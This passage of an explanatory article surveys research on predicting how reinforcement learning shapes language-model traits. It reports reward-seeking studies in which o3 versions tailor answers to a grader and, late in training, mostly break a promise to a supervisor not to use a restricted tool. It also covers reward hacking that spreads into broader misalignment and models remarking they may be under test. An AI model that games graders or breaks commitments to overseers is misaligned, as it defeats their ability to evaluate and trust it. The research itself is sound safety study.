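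In the paper's headline result, the change calculated from the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change at each step across the three seeds, and a slope of 1.02. This result doesn't test forecasting, because the calculation uses ω, which requires the model from after the step. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes that have happened, and say that a forecast would need a further rule for how the policy and the traits evolve.

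They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for each response that shows an unwanted trait. The law about totals covers this penalty, but not forms of the trait that the scoring misses.

### Forecasting before training

Researchers have already used training data to forecast the effects of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. In theory, DPO has the same optimal policy as reinforcement learning that uses a reward learned from those pairs and a KL penalty. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how DPO would change the values expressed by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. They compared the model's internal activity on the two responses in each pair and checked whether the difference pointed towards a given value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation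 of 0.741.

That is similar to the covariance formula, since it tests whether preferred responses have more of a trait than rejected ones. It also showed that DPO weakened the safety-related values that supervised training on example answers had strengthened in the model, a change that a designer might not have wanted.

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast because the model generates its own data, and the data change as the model does. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research approach this problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can find the cause of an unwanted trait and remove it. The team tested the framework on several models and training pipelines.

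*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of training, proposes that more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about how to earn reward. This could happen because variety limits how often the model can practise a trick that works on only one kind of task. In 10,000 rounds on a single kind of task, the model can practise such a trick up to 10,000 times. If the rounds are split equally among 100 kinds of task, it can practise each task's own trick at most 100 times, but it can still practise studying the grader in every round.

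The essay's toy model sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each approach starts with some level of skill and improves with use. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and carries over between tasks at least as well as the narrower skills, it comes to dominate once there are enough different tasks. The rarer it is at the start, the more tasks this takes.

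The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. A reader also objected that the toy model leaves out the effort that each kind of skill takes. Reasoning about the grader takes effort, and if it only adds to skills the model needs anyway, training might not favour it.

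### Models that follow what they believe the grader rewards

All the predictions so far assume that behaviour depends on the reward itself. But a language model can also reason about how someone will score its work, and it may act on its beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and stray text in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

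A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the models' beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set described a grader that rewards some feature of an answer while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set swapped the two preferences. The grader gap is

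(how often the feature appears if the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't) − (how often it appears if their preferences are swapped)

A large positive gap means the model favours the grader's preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models often identify such statements as a test and respond with whatever the testers appear to want.

The researchers started with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where a model has no reason of its own to prefer either option. They tested several versions of o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap tended to grow during training, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The gap changed little when the documents described a conflict between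 two other authorities, so training hadn't just made the model more obedient to anyone the documents described.

The next experiment tested a feature that matters for safety. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
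|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often when it had read no documents as when it believed the grader rewards finishing. This suggests it already acted as if finishing was what counted.

No reinforcement learning took place between reading the documents and taking the test, so the reward error was the same in both columns. The difference came entirely from what the model believed. To predict the direction of change in a model like this, a designer has to consider the error as the model understands it. Even then, the prediction applies only where the model expects someone to grade it. As Højmark and colleagues point out, the grader's approval is undefined when no grader is present, so it can't guide behaviour.

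The method passed some checks on models with known tendencies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average grader gap on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, but far less in the version of Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research judged to have absorbed cheating less deeply. The team also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each copy sided most with its own target. But a commenter on the team's forum post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, notes that the copy trained to please users didn't clearly side with them against the grader on three of four broader coding tests.

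In the same discussion, one researcher expected that training on false documents might stop working on more capable models, which could detect that the documents don't fit with everything else they have learned.

Thinking about the grader doesn't always do much harm. The discussion quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports that researchers suppressed internal activity linked to awareness of a grader. This reduced some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, but the researchers saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

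### A replication that failed

It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning generally makes models seek reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji did not find the effect when trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so both results may be right. OpenAI probably trained o3 for longer and on a wider range of tasks, so the theory about varied training would predict more reward-seeking in o3. But nobody has tested this by varying the number of tasks while keeping the model the same. The failed replication also came from a course project, which may have been too small to detect a weak effect.

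A related habit did grow when Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model remarked that it might be taking a test. It almost never made such remarks during its initial training on text. They became much more common with supervised training, fell sharply with direct preference optimization (DPO), and increased again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data roughly doubled their frequency.

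A model can notice a test without acting to please the tester, so this doesn't contradict the failed replication. It does make forecasting harder, because three stages of training moved one habit up, down and up again, and a covariance measured before the first stage would be of little use for predicting the change in the third.

### The same hack under a different description

A larger limitation of the covariance formula is that it treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on prompts that training didn't include. Real models share parameters across prompts, so what they learn on one task can change how they behave on others.

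MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also behaved worse in unrelated situations. They reduced the effect with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable in that setting. Højmark and colleagues suggest that this works by bringing what the designer asks for closer to what the grader rewards, but they describe it as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

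Suppose a grader gives 1 point to any program that passes its tests, and a model learns to make the tests pass without solving the problem. The model gets that point whether the prompt forbids the trick or permits it, so g is the same in both cases. On the training tasks, both methods predict more cheating under either prompt. But the prompt affects what the model learns about itself or its instructions. Using the trick is disobedient only if the prompt forbids it, and a model that practises disobedience in training can become disobedient on other tasks too.

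A designer could try to include this by measuring a second trait, such as ignoring instructions, and calculating its covariance with the reward. The covariance is positive with the strict prompt, because responses that cheat also ignore instructions, and about zero with the permissive prompt. This gives the right direction for MacDiarmid and colleagues' result, but only because we chose the trait after seeing the result.

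How a model finds out about a hack may also matter. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that learned to hack its reward in two settings, one using prompts and the other using training documents. The prompt setting produced the most extreme behaviour, but some of the document runs had a higher overall rate of bad behaviour. Which setting looks worse therefore depends on whether we measure the frequency or the severity of the misbehaviour.
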